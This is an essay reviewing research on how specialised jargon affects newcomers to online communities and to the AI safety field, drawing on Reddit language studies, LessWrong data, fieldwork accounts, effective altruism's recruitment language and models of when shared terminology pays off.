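The jargon experiments followed readers for a few minutes. Online communities keep years of their members' posts, so researchers can compare people's first comments with later ones and see who stays. Most of this research uses Reddit, a site with thousands of discussion forums called subreddits. None of it tracks the use of "steelman", "crux" or "update". One study includes LessWrong, but it looks at kinds of argument and doesn't follow newcomers.

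On Reddit's main science forum, people who stayed sounded more like established members in their first comment than people who left did. Screening out newcomers who sound different would produce that pattern, but so would other things. Across Reddit as a whole, people who later left imitated their communities better than people who stayed, so sounding like a member doesn't mean someone will stay.

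### Measuring distance from a community's language

Researchers usually start by building a simple language model of a community, which records how likely each word is to follow the one before it. They then check how well the model predicts a new comment. The score, called cross-entropy, is higher when the words are more surprising. For a comment of $N$ words:

$$H = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})$$

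Here $P(w_i \mid w_{i-1})$ is the probability that the model assigns to the $i$-th word given the previous one. Suppose that one comment in 32 on a forum starts with "my", and that the next word is "crux" one time in 128 and "worry" one time in 512. With logarithms to base 2, "my crux" scores (5 + 7)/2 = 6 and "my worry" scores (5 + 9)/2 = 7. The wording of "my worry" is therefore further from the forum's language, even if both writers were making the same point.

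Zhang, Hamilton and colleagues (2017), in *Community Identity and User Engagement in a Multi-Community Landscape*, used these scores to define the acculturation gap. It is the difference between the average score of outsiders and the average score of active members, as a proportion of the members' score:

$$\text{Acculturation gap} = \frac{H_{\text{outsiders}} - H_{\text{members}}}{H_{\text{members}}}$$

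If the outsiders on the invented forum averaged 7 and the members 6, the gap would be about 17%. Real gaps can be much smaller. In *Explain like I am a Scientist*, August, Card and colleagues (2020) found that on r/science, people who commented only once averaged 7.37 and established contributors averaged 7.16, a gap of about 3%. A negative gap would mean that outsiders matched the community's language better than its own members did.

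The measure has two weaknesses for studying rationalist vocabulary. It depends only on which words people use, so a newcomer who misunderstands "update" will score the same as someone who uses it correctly. It also mixes style with subject. An engineer who writes about computer chips on a philosophical forum will look like an outsider however well she knows the forum's habits.

### Distinctive communities keep people for a month

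Zhang and colleagues applied the measure to 283 subreddits in 2013 and 2014. They called a community distinctive if its members used many nouns that were rarer on the rest of Reddit, such as "risotto" on the cooking forum. They called it dynamic if its nouns changed quickly from month to month, as they do among Seahawks football fans, who always have new games and players to discuss. The table shows how strongly each quality correlated with how long people stayed, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

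| | Proportion of users who return the next month | Average length of stay |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctive language | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| Fast-changing language | 0.70 | 0.41 |

More distinctive communities kept more of their users from one month to the next, but their users didn't stay longer overall. Communities that had something new to talk about tended to keep more users each month and also to have users who stayed longer.

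The monthly result could come from screening alone. Suppose 100 people comment on a forum and 15 of them return the next month. If stranger language puts off 60 of the casual visitors before they write anything, only 40 people comment. The same 15 return, so the retention rate is 38% instead of 15%. Another, more innocent explanation for the correlation is that people who care enough about a narrow subject to look for a forum on it tend to come back.

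The acculturation gap was positive in 60% of the communities, so in the rest outsiders matched the language at least as well as members did. It was largest in distinctive communities with stable language, like the cooking forum, but was also large in extremely dynamic ones, like the Seahawks forum. LessWrong's unusual words and its canonical text, which is over fifteen years old, should put it near the cooking forum, while its discussions of AI change almost as fast as those on the Seahawks forum. Either similarity would suggest a large gap, but this is a guess based on other communities, and many of their distinctive words, such as "risotto", have no plainer equivalent.

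### Do members learn the language or arrive with it?

If a community teaches newcomers its language, those who stay should at first write like those who leave, then change as they take part. If the language screens people, the two groups should differ from the start. August and colleagues tested this on r/science, where 57% of contributors in 2018 posted or commented once and never returned. Established contributors there use many scientific terms and cautious words such as "suggests". They rarely write "I" or "my", and the forum's rules forbid personal anecdotes.

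First comments by people who became regulars averaged 7.30, compared with 7.40 for people who commented once and left. So part of the difference was there from the start, as screening predicts. But each score is an average over 250 comments, and single comments vary far more, so a moderator could hardly have told from one first comment who would stay.

The regulars seem to have learned something too. Their comments as a whole averaged 7.16, or 0.14 less than their first ones, though the two figures come from separate samples. When the researchers followed 1,000 regulars through up to fifty comments each, the correlation between comment number and distance from the forum's language was only −0.027. Even steady learning would produce a weak correlation here, because the researchers scored only the first ten words of each comment, and scores based on so few words vary widely.

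August and colleagues conclude that specialised language has a gatekeeping effect. They may be right, but nobody asked the people who left why they did. One of the comments they print from people who commented only once is about the writer's own experience with Adderall, and someone who only wanted to mention that may never have planned to return. People who stayed may have read the forum for months before commenting and learned its language that way, much as Lave and Wenger would expect. If the data begin with a person's first comment, we can't tell whether they learned the language by reading the forum or already wrote that way when they found it.

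First posts, which start a discussion, showed no clear difference between people who stayed and people who left. August and colleagues think newcomers follow the rules more closely when they address the whole forum. If so, people who would otherwise sound like outsiders can adapt at once when a forum states its rules. But posts on r/science have to link to published research, and that requirement may account for much of the similarity.

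The newest study of this kind, *Modeling Group Socialization in Online Communities* (Koshy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), compares newcomers with long-time users directly. It treats each person's comments as a mixture of the community's own language and the language of other subreddits where that person has been active. In seven of nine forums, people used less of the community's language in their first five comments than later on. There was no clear difference in the other two. The community's own language made up about 85% of the mixture in three forums with strict rules and about 40% in three relaxed ones.

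Koshy and colleagues also asked whether newcomers change the community in return. For about a hundred growing subreddits, they compared their mixture with a model in which everyone adopts the community's language. The mixture made better predictions overall, but almost all of its advantage came from one month out of seven. In the other months, the two were within about 2% of each other. So most of what people wrote followed the community, although some of this conformity is just keeping to the subject, as when people who join a football forum write about football.

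Strict forums also look more uniform because moderators remove what doesn't fit. August and colleagues had to leave out deleted comments. LessWrong moderators review new users' first contributions before anyone else sees them, so the published record would make newcomers sound more like members than they really do.

### Members who stop changing

In 2013 Cristian Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues published an influential study of two forums where people review beer. New members picked up words that were spreading, such as "aroma" and the names of fruits, but later stopped adopting new ones while the forum's language kept changing. *The speaker shapes the language and the language shapes the speaker*, a blog post about the study, reports that members typically stopped a third of the way through their time in the community, whether they stayed one year or ten. Members who adopted few of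 the new words were more likely to leave early.

This is the clearest evidence here that newcomers learn a community's language, but it doesn't show whether they learn anything else. Someone who starts writing "aroma" may have begun to smell beer more carefully, or may have noticed that other reviewers use the word. The timing also suggests that language and commitment affect each other. Members who leave after three years stop adapting after about one, while those who stay for nine keep adapting for three. People may stop picking up new words because they are already losing interest.

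Because old members stop changing how they write, a gap between their language and newcomers' may mean that the old members are out of date rather than that the newcomers have failed to learn. On LessWrong, someone who joined in 2012 might still recommend steelmanning, while a newcomer who has read the later arguments might ask people to pass an Ideological Turing Test instead.

*#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* (2017) examined a pro-eating-disorder community on Instagram whose members deliberately misspelled its hashtags. Committed newcomers led the move to increasingly unusual spellings but later went back to standard ones, whereas the beer reviewers kept the language habits of their early days.

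### People who fitted in and left

*All Who Wander* (Tan and Lee, 2015) found that people who left Reddit had matched the language of the communities they posted in more closely than people who stayed, the opposite of what the beer forums suggest. Among people who had written at least fifty posts, it compared the first fifty posts of 43,910 who later stopped posting anywhere on the site with those of 75,708 who kept posting. How well people matched the language was the most useful predictor of who would leave, and their earliest posts predicted this better than their later ones.

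This surprised Tan and Lee, but where people posted may partly explain it. Those who left moved between communities about half as often as those who stayed, and they preferred larger ones. It is probably easier to sound right on a few big forums than on a dozen small ones with their own habits. Tan and Lee suspect that the people who left were trying to stay involved but didn't explore enough to find communities they really enjoyed.

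The two studies also define leaving differently. The beer reviewers who left had quit one forum, whereas the Reddit users had quit the whole site. Someone who quits LessWrong for a job on a safety team would have left by the first definition, even though they still work in AI safety. Fluent users were more likely to leave Reddit, which is more like leaving the field.

### Votes for the right style

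Signalling predicts that communities reward people for sounding like members. In *Characterizing the Language of Online Communities and its Relation to Community Reception*, Tran and Ostendorf (2016) measured how closely people matched the style of eight subreddits and compared this with the votes they received. To separate style from subject, they kept only about 850 common or typical words and replaced every other word with its part of speech, such as "noun".

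In all eight subreddits, people who matched the community's style had more well-liked comments, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.45. For whole discussions, the correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.53. Matching the community's usual topics correlated much more weakly with being well liked, at 0.04 to 0.18 for individuals and mostly close to zero or negative for discussions. ChangeMyView, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, is the closest of the eight to what rationalists are trying to do, and the style correlation for its members was 0.45.

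That result fits signalling, but the method helped to produce it. Tran and Ostendorf based their measure of each community's style only on comments with a positive score, which excluded about 17% of comments on ChangeMyView. They tested the measure on other discussions, but it still partly reflected what voters like. Their measure of success also favours people who comment a lot, since it counts how many comments did well. Readers may also vote for a style because it is useful. For example, a person who asks clear questions on ChangeMyView may get votes because the questions help.

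People who later left Reddit matched their communities' language better than others did, yet Tan and Lee found that their posts got worse votes. This is a problem for the simplest version of signalling, because fluency didn't earn them approval, or at least not enough to make up for whatever else was wrong with their posts. In the research survey *Computational Sociolinguistics*, Nguyen, Doğruöz and colleagues (2015) also stress that people choose how to speak and can use language to present themselves in a certain way. So someone can sound like a member when it helps and drop the style elsewhere.

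### How people argue on LessWrong

Na and DeDeo (2022), in *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild*, compared ChangeMyView with 25,841 posts and 708,807 replies from LessWrong. They began with words that express doubt or certainty, and used an algorithm to find which words and phrases tended to appear together on ChangeMyView. The algorithm sorted 1,506 of these words and phrases into six patterns. They then counted the same patterns on LessWrong and checked whether comments dominated by one pattern scored above or below the average of 3.53 points.

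| Pattern | Example | Share on ChangeMyView | Share on LessWrong | Effect on LessWrong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance and presumption | "never said" | 14.4% | 7.4% | +0.02 |
| Definitions and clarity | "distinction between" | 12.8% | 15.0% | −0.11 |
| Deduction and certainty | "can't prove" | 11.2% | 18.1% | −0.17 |
| Causation and examples | "mainly because" | 15.8% | 15.8% | +0.09 |
| Induction and probability | "more likely" | 16.1% | 20.7% | −0.37 |
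| Personal and anecdotal | "seemed like" | 29.6% | 23.0% | +0.54 |

LessWrong users talked more about probability than people on ChangeMyView, as expected, and the difference was larger for proof and certainty. Their complaints that a point was irrelevant, or that they had never said something attributed to them, were about half as frequent. Such complaints are more likely on ChangeMyView because people go there to argue against someone's opinion, so the difference may not be a sign of better manners. The personal pattern was the most common on both forums.

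More surprisingly, LessWrong users gave fewer points to comments full of probability phrases and more to personal ones. The penalty for probability phrases was smaller within each of five topics than overall, so part of the overall penalty probably reflects which topics attract such phrases. In discussions of AI, the penalty was a negligible 0.01 points. Still, there is no sign that a newcomer could have gained votes by writing "more likely" more often. The personal language also includes phrases such as "definitely agree", which may get votes because they are pleasant.

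These results provide little evidence about the rationalist vocabulary itself. The phrases come from ChangeMyView, where few people would write "my crux", and "more likely" is ordinary English. Na and DeDeo also didn't separate new members from old ones, so people may already have talked about probability before they joined.

ChangeMyView users, unlike LessWrong users, can mark a comment that changed their mind. About 1.35% of replies got this mark. Replies dominated by probability phrases were 15% more likely than average to get it, but they received no more upvotes than other replies. So votes are a poor guide to whether anyone has changed their mind, and the LessWrong data can't show whether its members do so more readily than other people.

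### A study that would follow the words

A study of "crux", "steelman" and "update" could start with the comments of everyone who joined LessWrong in, say, 2015 to 2021, before newcomers could have a chatbot write for them. Readers who didn't know when a comment was written would have to judge whether it used "update" and "crux" in their special senses, and mark comments that expressed the same ideas in plain English. Counting the words alone would miss a newcomer who asks "What would change your mind?" and would wrongly count one who calls every reason a crux as having learned the term.

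The three mechanisms predict different things. If the words teach, people who start using "crux" should also start naming what would change their minds more often, in whatever words, and should concede more often when that point turns out to be wrong. If they signal, a comment with "I updated" should get more votes than a similar one with "I now think it's more likely". If they screen, newcomers who replied to a comment full of jargon should be less likely to return than those who replied to a plain one. The researchers would need the moderators' help to include rejected comments, because LessWrong publishes those without names.

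Even so, people who reply to difficult comments may differ from people who reply to easy ones. An experiment could avoid this problem by showing pop-up definitions to a random half of new users. If 10% of newcomers normally return the next month, as on r/science, detecting a rise to 12% would take about 7,600 people. In 2023 LessWrong's moderators were accepting two or three comments a day from fairly new users, so the forum would need at least eight years to reach that number. Detecting a rise to 15% would take about 1,400 people, which the forum could reach in a year and a half at that rate, or sooner if other forums joined in.

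The researchers should also ask people for permission to link their accounts to their later work, because someone who stops posting on LessWrong may have given up on AI safety or may have joined a team and be too busy running experiments to read the site.

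## Fieldwork and newcomers' accounts from AI safety

Forum records show when someone stops posting, but finding out why requires interviewing or observing people. Researchers and journalists who have done this in AI safety describe a close-knit community that outsiders find hard to enter. They attribute the difficulty partly to language, but give at least as much weight to personal connections and disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The newcomers' stories are anecdotes, so they can show what kinds of barriers exist but not how many people each one stops.

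### How the community grows

In April 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton University published "Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" in the journal *First Monday*. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and its own methods of producing knowledge. According to an announcement from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, they studied this community by looking at web forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

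The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads about superintelligence and finds forums that debate the future of AI. Reading them convinces her to work on AI risk. She takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in her spare time. She would pick up words like "crux" along the way without studying them, much as Lave and Wenger would expect. An engineer who switches to AI safety at forty has missed the campus group and may have to learn the words, the arguments and the names all at once.

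Ahmed and colleagues also found members of the community throughout the tech industry, universities and policy organisations. This is compatible with the common complaint that AI safety is cut off from the world, because people can work in many different places and still mostly read and trust each other.

The study deliberately leaves out parallel groups, such as AI ethics, so it can't show whether AI safety is more closed than other specialised fields. Ahmed and colleagues reasonably think people need to understand the community's culture to evaluate its claims, but a belief that spread through campus groups and prize competitions may still be true.

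The abstract and introduction describe web forums as one way the community grows and spreads its ideas, but they make no claim about jargon. Even evidence that a community shares jargon wouldn't show that the jargon keeps anyone out.

When someone posted the paper's opening on LessWrong, it drew three comments, none of them about the argument. One commenter found its large blocks of prose hard to read and had trouble working out the main point, which suggests that academic writing can put off rationalists too.

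### What AI safety gained and lost outside universities

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own system for training people, funding projects and publishing results. Their separation from academia was only partly their choice. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently.

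The main gain was speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and by then newer AI models have replaced the leading ones. Researchers who post their work online can get detailed comments much sooner, and anyone can read it for free. They also avoid some of the worst problems with peer review in computer science, where overworked reviewers increasingly use ChatGPT to do their reviews. Nonprofits can give researchers much of the freedom of a university and let them work faster.

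This meant less outside scrutiny and less of the public trust that established science enjoys. Language-processing researchers complain that newcomers to interpretability research ignore mainstream academic venues and reinvent existing methods. Another group of researchers compared studies of "scheming" by AI systems with ape-language research from fifty years ago. They took the risk of scheming seriously, but feared that a small circle of like-minded authors would see what they expected to see.

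Keivan Navaie's pilot study in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* checked ten alignment papers. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks, as rationalists would want, but none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main result. Ten papers is a tiny sample, and Navaie notes that independent replications are uncommon in mainstream AI research too. Still, the results illustrate that a community can be good at admitting doubt without getting outsiders to check its work.

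Language contributes to the separation between AI safety and mainstream machine learning, and it is a barrier for people on both sides. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons AI safety researchers gave him for not publishing in ordinary machine-learning venues. Some were too busy, and some already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to. Others said they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper.

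The criticism also comes from inside the movement. The EA Forum post *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* has a section headed "Too insular". Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the community sounded the alarm before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. "Normies" is insiders' slang for ordinary people and is probably a poor choice of word for recruiting them.

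### People drawn in and people put off

The best evidence that rationalist writing attracts people to AI safety is that, according to Transformer, many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's work on existential risk and his Harry Potter fan fiction with shaping their decision to join the field. These accounts leave out the people he put off, so they can't show whether he attracted more people than he repelled. But they do count against the idea that the texts only keep people out.

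Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, compared academics' old suspicion of the field to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger has written that some established academics think LessWrong users are very confident about things they know little about. One claim that provokes this reaction is that AI systems might base decisions on what other, imagined AI systems would do. Understanding that claim takes no special vocabulary, and some academics dislike the idea itself.

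*The Seeker's Game*, a set of interview-based vignettes about people in the San Francisco Bay Area, gives the clearest account of style as a barrier. A man it calls Adrian thinks best in a free-flowing way, with parables and anecdotes. He expects rationalists to dismiss writing in that style, so before posting on LessWrong he does what he calls translating, which means restructuring the text and adding citations and explicit arguments.

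The translation helps his readers in one way, since a citation is easier to check than a parable. But they see arguments he added afterwards instead of the thinking that led him to his view. This is close to the rationalisation that the Sequences warn against. Established writers can evidently use parables openly, as Yudkowsky did in many of his essays, while a newcomer feels obliged to hide them.

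Adrian's problem would remain even if everyone stopped saying "crux" and "update", because it concerns what counts as a proper argument. Someone writing in a second language might have to translate twice, first into English and then into the forum's style. The accent experiment described earlier suggests that jargon would add to the burden when such a person speaks.

Other newcomers may accept the ideas too easily. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach* warns that people in introductory reading groups may skim the texts and leave believing the conclusions without understanding the arguments. Some may notice that they're confused and accept the conclusions anyway. The post acknowledges that people might do useful work even if they can't make the case for AI risk themselves. But a group leader who measures success by how many participants agree at the end will count those who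 agree without understanding.

A reader responding to the Transformer article blamed the field's poor public communication on insularity. The reader argued that researchers mostly talk to each other and never develop accessible language for their work. The reader also said they publish technical papers without explaining them to other people, and appeal to calculations about billions of future lives when they could tell human stories. The reader wanted better explanations and examples, which take more work than replacing a few words.

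### Plain words with two meanings

Mollie Gleiberman (2023) argued in *Effective Altruism and the strategic ambiguity of 'doing good'* that effective altruism, a major route into AI safety, used ordinary words in one sense with the public and in another among committed members. Newcomers may miss a second meaning like this, whereas they can see that an unfamiliar term is something they need to learn.

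Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, followed the movement online for four years without taking part. She analysed 4,836 documents, including 849 from the EA Forum and 242 from LessWrong. She avoided interviews because the movement coaches members on how to talk to outsiders, and she expected people to be more candid with each other on the forums. The table gives some of her examples.

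| Phrase | What newcomers would take it to mean | What it often meant to core members |
|---|---|---|
| Impartiality | People matter equally wherever they were born | People matter equally whenever they are born, even in the distant future |
| Evidence and reason | Randomised trials and measured results | Estimates of expected value based on subjective probabilities |
| The world's most pressing problems | Poverty, preventable disease and factory farming | Unsafe AI, dangerous biotechnology and technological stagnation |
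| The most effective charities | Those that provide malaria nets or cash to poor people | Those that work on AI safety and other existential risks |

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which coordinates much of the movement, pictured recruitment as a funnel. Many people would enter after hearing about charity, and a few would become committed enough to build their careers around the movement's priorities. Gleiberman argues that the shared phrases formed a "credibility bridge" between the two ends of the funnel. Someone who had agreed to help others impartially could shift their focus from malaria to AI in small steps while the phrases stayed the same.

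Gleiberman is particularly critical of "inferential distance", the term for how much background a listener still needs. Yudkowsky's advice was to start from what the audience already accepts and justify each further step. She thinks this method can also lead people to an extreme conclusion without letting them stand back and check it against reality.

Some arithmetic supports her concern. Suppose an argument has eight steps, and a recruit is 90% sure of each one, assuming the earlier ones are right. The chance that the whole argument holds is

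$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

A recruit who finds every step convincing should still think the whole argument is more likely to fail than to hold. Someone who meets the steps one at a time over several months may never multiply their probabilities together. But the same problem applies to any long argument, including one in a physics lecture, and the conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

"Update" also appears in her evidence. In 2017 Kerry Vaughan, who worked on building the movement, recommended personal conversations because people "seem to update better" that way. Vaughan wanted to keep complicated ideas from getting garbled as they spread. But a listener who became more sceptical after hearing the whole argument would also have updated, and the Centre would have been unlikely to draw that person further down the funnel.

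### Were recruits misled?

Gleiberman shows convincingly that some influential people wanted to keep AI in the background. In 2011 a pseudonymous leader of Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, discussed a sister organisation with a high-school student on a forum. The leader said the organisation was right to talk publicly about lives saved and let its most committed members hear about existential risk. Yudkowsky wrote in 2015 that only sending money to Africa was immediately recognisable as good, so existential risk couldn't be the movement's public face.

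Recruits' reactions varied widely. One, who had joined to support proven charities, took several years to be persuaded about AI risk and "never felt duped". Jan Kulveit, who now runs summer programmes for gifted teenagers, agreed with the movement's focus on the far future but was uneasy that so little of its public material covered the subject. He thought the arrangement somewhat resembled "a conspiracy or a church". Another organiser had heard people complain of a bait and switch. Gleiberman quotes later guides for local groups that warn against giving this impression and advise organisers to mention AI early.

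The movement's 2017 survey reported that new members usually started with poverty and became more interested in AI over time. Gleiberman treats this as a sign that the funnel worked, and some members do describe changing their minds. But the same pattern could appear if members who cared most about poverty were more likely to leave. Suppose 70 of 100 new members care most about poverty and 30 about AI. If 21 of the poverty group and 24 of the AI group remain after five years, the proportion who favour AI will have risen from 30% to 53% without anyone changing their mind. Gleiberman notes that many people who resisted the emphasis on AI do seem to have drifted away.

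The best reply to her is that the ambiguity comes from the idea itself. One effective altruist pointed out that "do the most good you can" leads to malaria nets if you think nobody can reliably influence the distant future, and to AI safety if you think somebody can. Two honest people can therefore use the phrase for very different projects. But this doesn't explain why some leaders decided which meaning the public should hear first.

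In *Contra DeBoer On Movement Shell Games*, Scott Alexander answered a related charge from the writer Freddie deBoer, who had called effective altruism a shell game because everyone already agrees with its appealing parts. Alexander replied that anyone who seriously tries to calculate how to do the most good will be drawn towards existential risk, because the calculation favours it under many assumptions. People who move from malaria to AI may therefore have been persuaded by an argument rather than tricked. This is a fair defence of their reasoning, but Alexander is a less reliable source on how the movement presented itself. Gleiberman quotes a 2015 post in which he wrote that supporters of AI risk charities, himself included, should be "kind of quiet about it" in public.

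This dispute matters for plain language because a phrase like "doing good" is easy to read but can still mislead newcomers about what a group means by it. The term "existential risk" may put some people off at their first meeting, but they can ask what it means. People who hear only about "the world's most pressing problems" have no reason to ask, and may volunteer for a year before discovering that the group means something other than they assumed.

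### Barriers that have little to do with words

Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing people for a new team, told Transformer that it is much easier to take someone he already knows. He has to vet strangers who apply. That's sensible for a small team in a hurry, but an experienced engineer could write a clear application and still lose to a friend of the team. Her references may not save Altair much work if they are from people he has never heard of.

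The Alignment Forum, where many researchers discuss technical work, has a similar rule. New members have to earn the trust of existing ones, for example by posting a lot of good material on LessWrong. Working on alignment professionally isn't enough. *From Paperclips to Bombs* adds that on LessWrong, the votes of well-regarded users count for more. Style and connections are hard to separate because newcomers have to write in a way that established members like before those members will vouch for them.

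Location also matters, because the field is concentrated in London and the Bay Area, where colleagues often live together, date each other and share friends. One psychology researcher with experience of the field agrees that people get more opportunities if they go to the right parties. A researcher in Nairobi could learn the whole vocabulary and still never hear about a job mentioned at a social event in Berkeley.

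Many of those jobs have depended on a small group of donors with ties to effective altruism. The largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has given more than $205 million to work on advanced AI since January 2024 and is Transformer's main funder. The field may be becoming less dependent on these donors. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, as Britain, Canada, the EU and others set up or funded institutes, and that investors put about $268 million into safety start-ups. A newcomer who can apply to a government institute or a company has less need to impress the same few people.

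AI safety also has too few places for the people who want to join. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, and the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Off-putting language could still do harm by changing who applies, especially if it discourages experienced people with good jobs elsewhere.

Some barriers come from disagreement about what research is worth doing. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) interviewed experts about research on human participants in AI safety and AI ethics. The experts thought the two fields had similar goals but different methods. One said it was hard to connect people interested in human-centred AI with those who know about it, and another said AI safety didn't yet accept human studies as a necessary part of evaluation. A psychologist who knew the rationalist vocabulary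 would therefore still have to persuade colleagues that her experiments matter.

Those experts mostly saw the problem as a lack of access to people and knowledge, not a disagreement about what is important. But they already worked on safety or ethics, so people who reject the field's basic assumptions were unlikely to be among them. One person who had felt at home in effective altruism in the 2010s later became alienated from it for two reasons. The person didn't believe human-level AI was close, while the movement seemed to talk about little else, and disliked how far LessWrong's culture had spread. Plainer words might have helped a little with the dislike of LessWrong's culture, but they would only have made the disagreement about human-level AI clearer.

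## What a growing field gains and loses by using plainer language

A special term saves a little time whenever people who know it talk to each other, but newcomers lose time learning it or misunderstanding it. Whether the term saves time overall depends partly on how many of the listeners are new, so one that worked well on a small forum can take more time than it saves in a field that is hiring quickly.

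*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of 40% a year. Some of that growth may come from more thorough counting, because the curves fitted to the 2025 data rise by only 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for everyone else. Commenters thought its list of organisations missed many academics and Chinese groups, while an employee of one listed research centre thought only about a quarter of the centre's work belonged on the list.

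### When a term stops paying for itself

Suppose each member of the field hears or reads "crux" 100 times a year, and each use saves three seconds, counting both the speaker's time and the listener's. The word then saves five minutes per member each year. Suppose also that a newcomer spends five minutes learning the word and misunderstands it four times in the first year, and that each misunderstanding wastes five minutes. This uses up 25 minutes per newcomer, so the word saves time overall only if newcomers make up less than a fifth of the field.

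In general, the net time a term saves per member per year is

$$us - f(L + kc)$$

Here $u$ is the number of uses, $s$ the time saved by each, $L$ the time a newcomer takes to learn the term, $k$ the number of misunderstandings in the first year and $c$ the time each one wastes. The proportion of members in their first year, $f$, depends on the growth rate $g$ and the proportion $d$ who leave each year:

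$$f = \frac{g + d}{1 + g}$$

If 5% of a field's members leave each year, newcomers make up about 14% of the field when it grows by 10% a year and 32% when it grows by 40%. The table compares "crux" with two other terms, again using invented numbers. "Update" saves one second on each of 120 uses, takes five minutes to learn and causes three misunderstandings. "Unilateralist's curse" saves thirty seconds on each of 20 uses, takes ten minutes to learn and causes only one misunderstanding, because people who don't know the term realize they don't know it.

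| | Saved per member | Cost per newcomer | Stops paying when newcomers exceed | Net at 10% growth | Net at 40% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crux | 5 minutes | 25 minutes | 20% | +1.6 minutes | −3.0 minutes |
| Update | 2 minutes | 20 minutes | 10% | −0.7 minutes | −4.4 minutes |
| Unilateralist's curse | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 67% | +8.0 minutes | +5.2 minutes |

A term for an idea that takes a paragraph to explain is worth using at any likely rate of growth, while a term that replaces a short phrase may never be. "Crux" stops being worth using when the field grows by about 19% a year, slightly below the slowest growth estimate for AI safety. But this threshold depends heavily on how many newcomers already know the word. If half of them know it from LessWrong, it is still worth using at 40% growth.

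The time lost is also tiny. At 40% growth, "crux" would waste about 56 hours a year across 1,100 people, and thirty such terms would waste roughly one person's working year. The field would have about 350 newcomers a year, so if those thirty terms put off one in a hundred of them, it would lose three or four people. If the terms made everyone's work 1% better, it would gain the equivalent of eleven people's work. The time that plainer words would save therefore matters much less than whether the terms teach people something or drive them away.

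### One language, two languages or a translator

Some misunderstandings do far more harm than wasting five minutes. In 1994 two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq, killing everyone on board. One of several causes was that the Air Force counted helicopters as "aircraft" and the Army didn't. The fighter pilots didn't expect to meet American helicopters, the helicopter pilots didn't think they were breaking the rules, and none of them had any reason to look up the word.

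In *Language and the Theory of the Firm*, Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007) studied when groups in the same organisation should share a technical language. In their model, a salesman describes a customer's problem to an engineer, and both can learn only a limited number of words. The vaguer the word, the more possibilities the engineer has to check. The best language therefore has precise words for common problems and vague words for rare ones, so groups with different problems need different languages.

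Suppose two safety teams can each use only two words to describe three kinds of fault. The first team's problem is fault A 80% of the time, and faults B and C 10% each. The second team's problem is fault C 80% of the time, and faults A and B 10% each. Each team does best with one word for its usual fault and another for the other two, which leaves it an average of 1.2 possibilities to check per problem. If both teams use the first team's words, the first still checks 1.2 but the second checks 1.9, so the average across both teams rises to 1.55.

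Sharing a language lets the teams help each other, so it pays if they solve enough extra problems to make up for the extra checking. With $\lambda$ for the cost of each check as a proportion of the value of solving a problem, the teams need to solve more problems by a factor of at least

$$\frac{1 - 1.2\lambda}{1 - 1.55\lambda}$$

They need to solve about 10% more problems if a check uses up 20% of that value, and 37% more if it uses up 40%.

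The teams could also keep their own languages and hire a translator. According to Crémer and colleagues, this tends to be best when vague words cause fairly large losses. If the losses are small, everyone should share a language, and if they are very large, the teams should work separately. Partly shared dialects are never best in the basic model, because people who can learn only a few words do better learning ones they can use with everyone. Crémer and colleagues consider this result too strong, since real people differ in how many words they can learn.

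Their model leaves out signalling and assumes that a firm can choose its language, which nobody can do for AI safety. But it does draw attention to who has to make the extra effort. In the example, when both teams used the first team's words, the second team's work became much harder and the first team's got no harder. If rationalists ask machine-learning engineers and officials to learn rationalist terms, the engineers and officials do most of the extra work, whereas if everyone uses plain English, the rationalists do some of it because they have to write longer sentences.

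### Growth doesn't simplify vocabulary by itself

A growing group might drop its odd words without anyone deciding to. *Larger communities create more systematic languages*, by Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari, provides some support for this. In their experiment, 144 Dutch speakers invented languages in groups of four or eight. In each pair, one person typed made-up words to describe a moving shape, and the other had to pick the right scene out of eight. Everyone changed partners each round.

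The first labels were arbitrary, but many groups later built labels from reusable parts. In one language, "wowo-ik" meant a particular shape ("wowo") moving up ("i") and to the right ("k"). The groups of eight developed more systematic languages than the groups of four, and did so faster. Members of the larger groups also understood each other about as well as members of the smaller groups did, though each pair had spent less time together.

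Raviv and colleagues found that languages became more systematic after rounds in which people had used many different labels for the same scene, and concluded that hearing this variety pushes people towards general rules. *Speaker Input Variability Does Not Explain Why Larger Populations Have Simpler Languages* disputes that explanation. *The Relationship Between Community Size and Iconicity in Sign Languages* points to another difficulty for larger communities, whose members are more likely to talk to strangers who know different things.

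*Language Structures May Adapt to the Sociolinguistic Environment* cites two conflicting studies of real languages. One linked larger numbers of native speakers to fewer grammatical cases, while the other found a link only with the proportion of second-language speakers. If the second study is right, hiring internationally may put more pressure on AI safety to simplify its language than hiring more people would.

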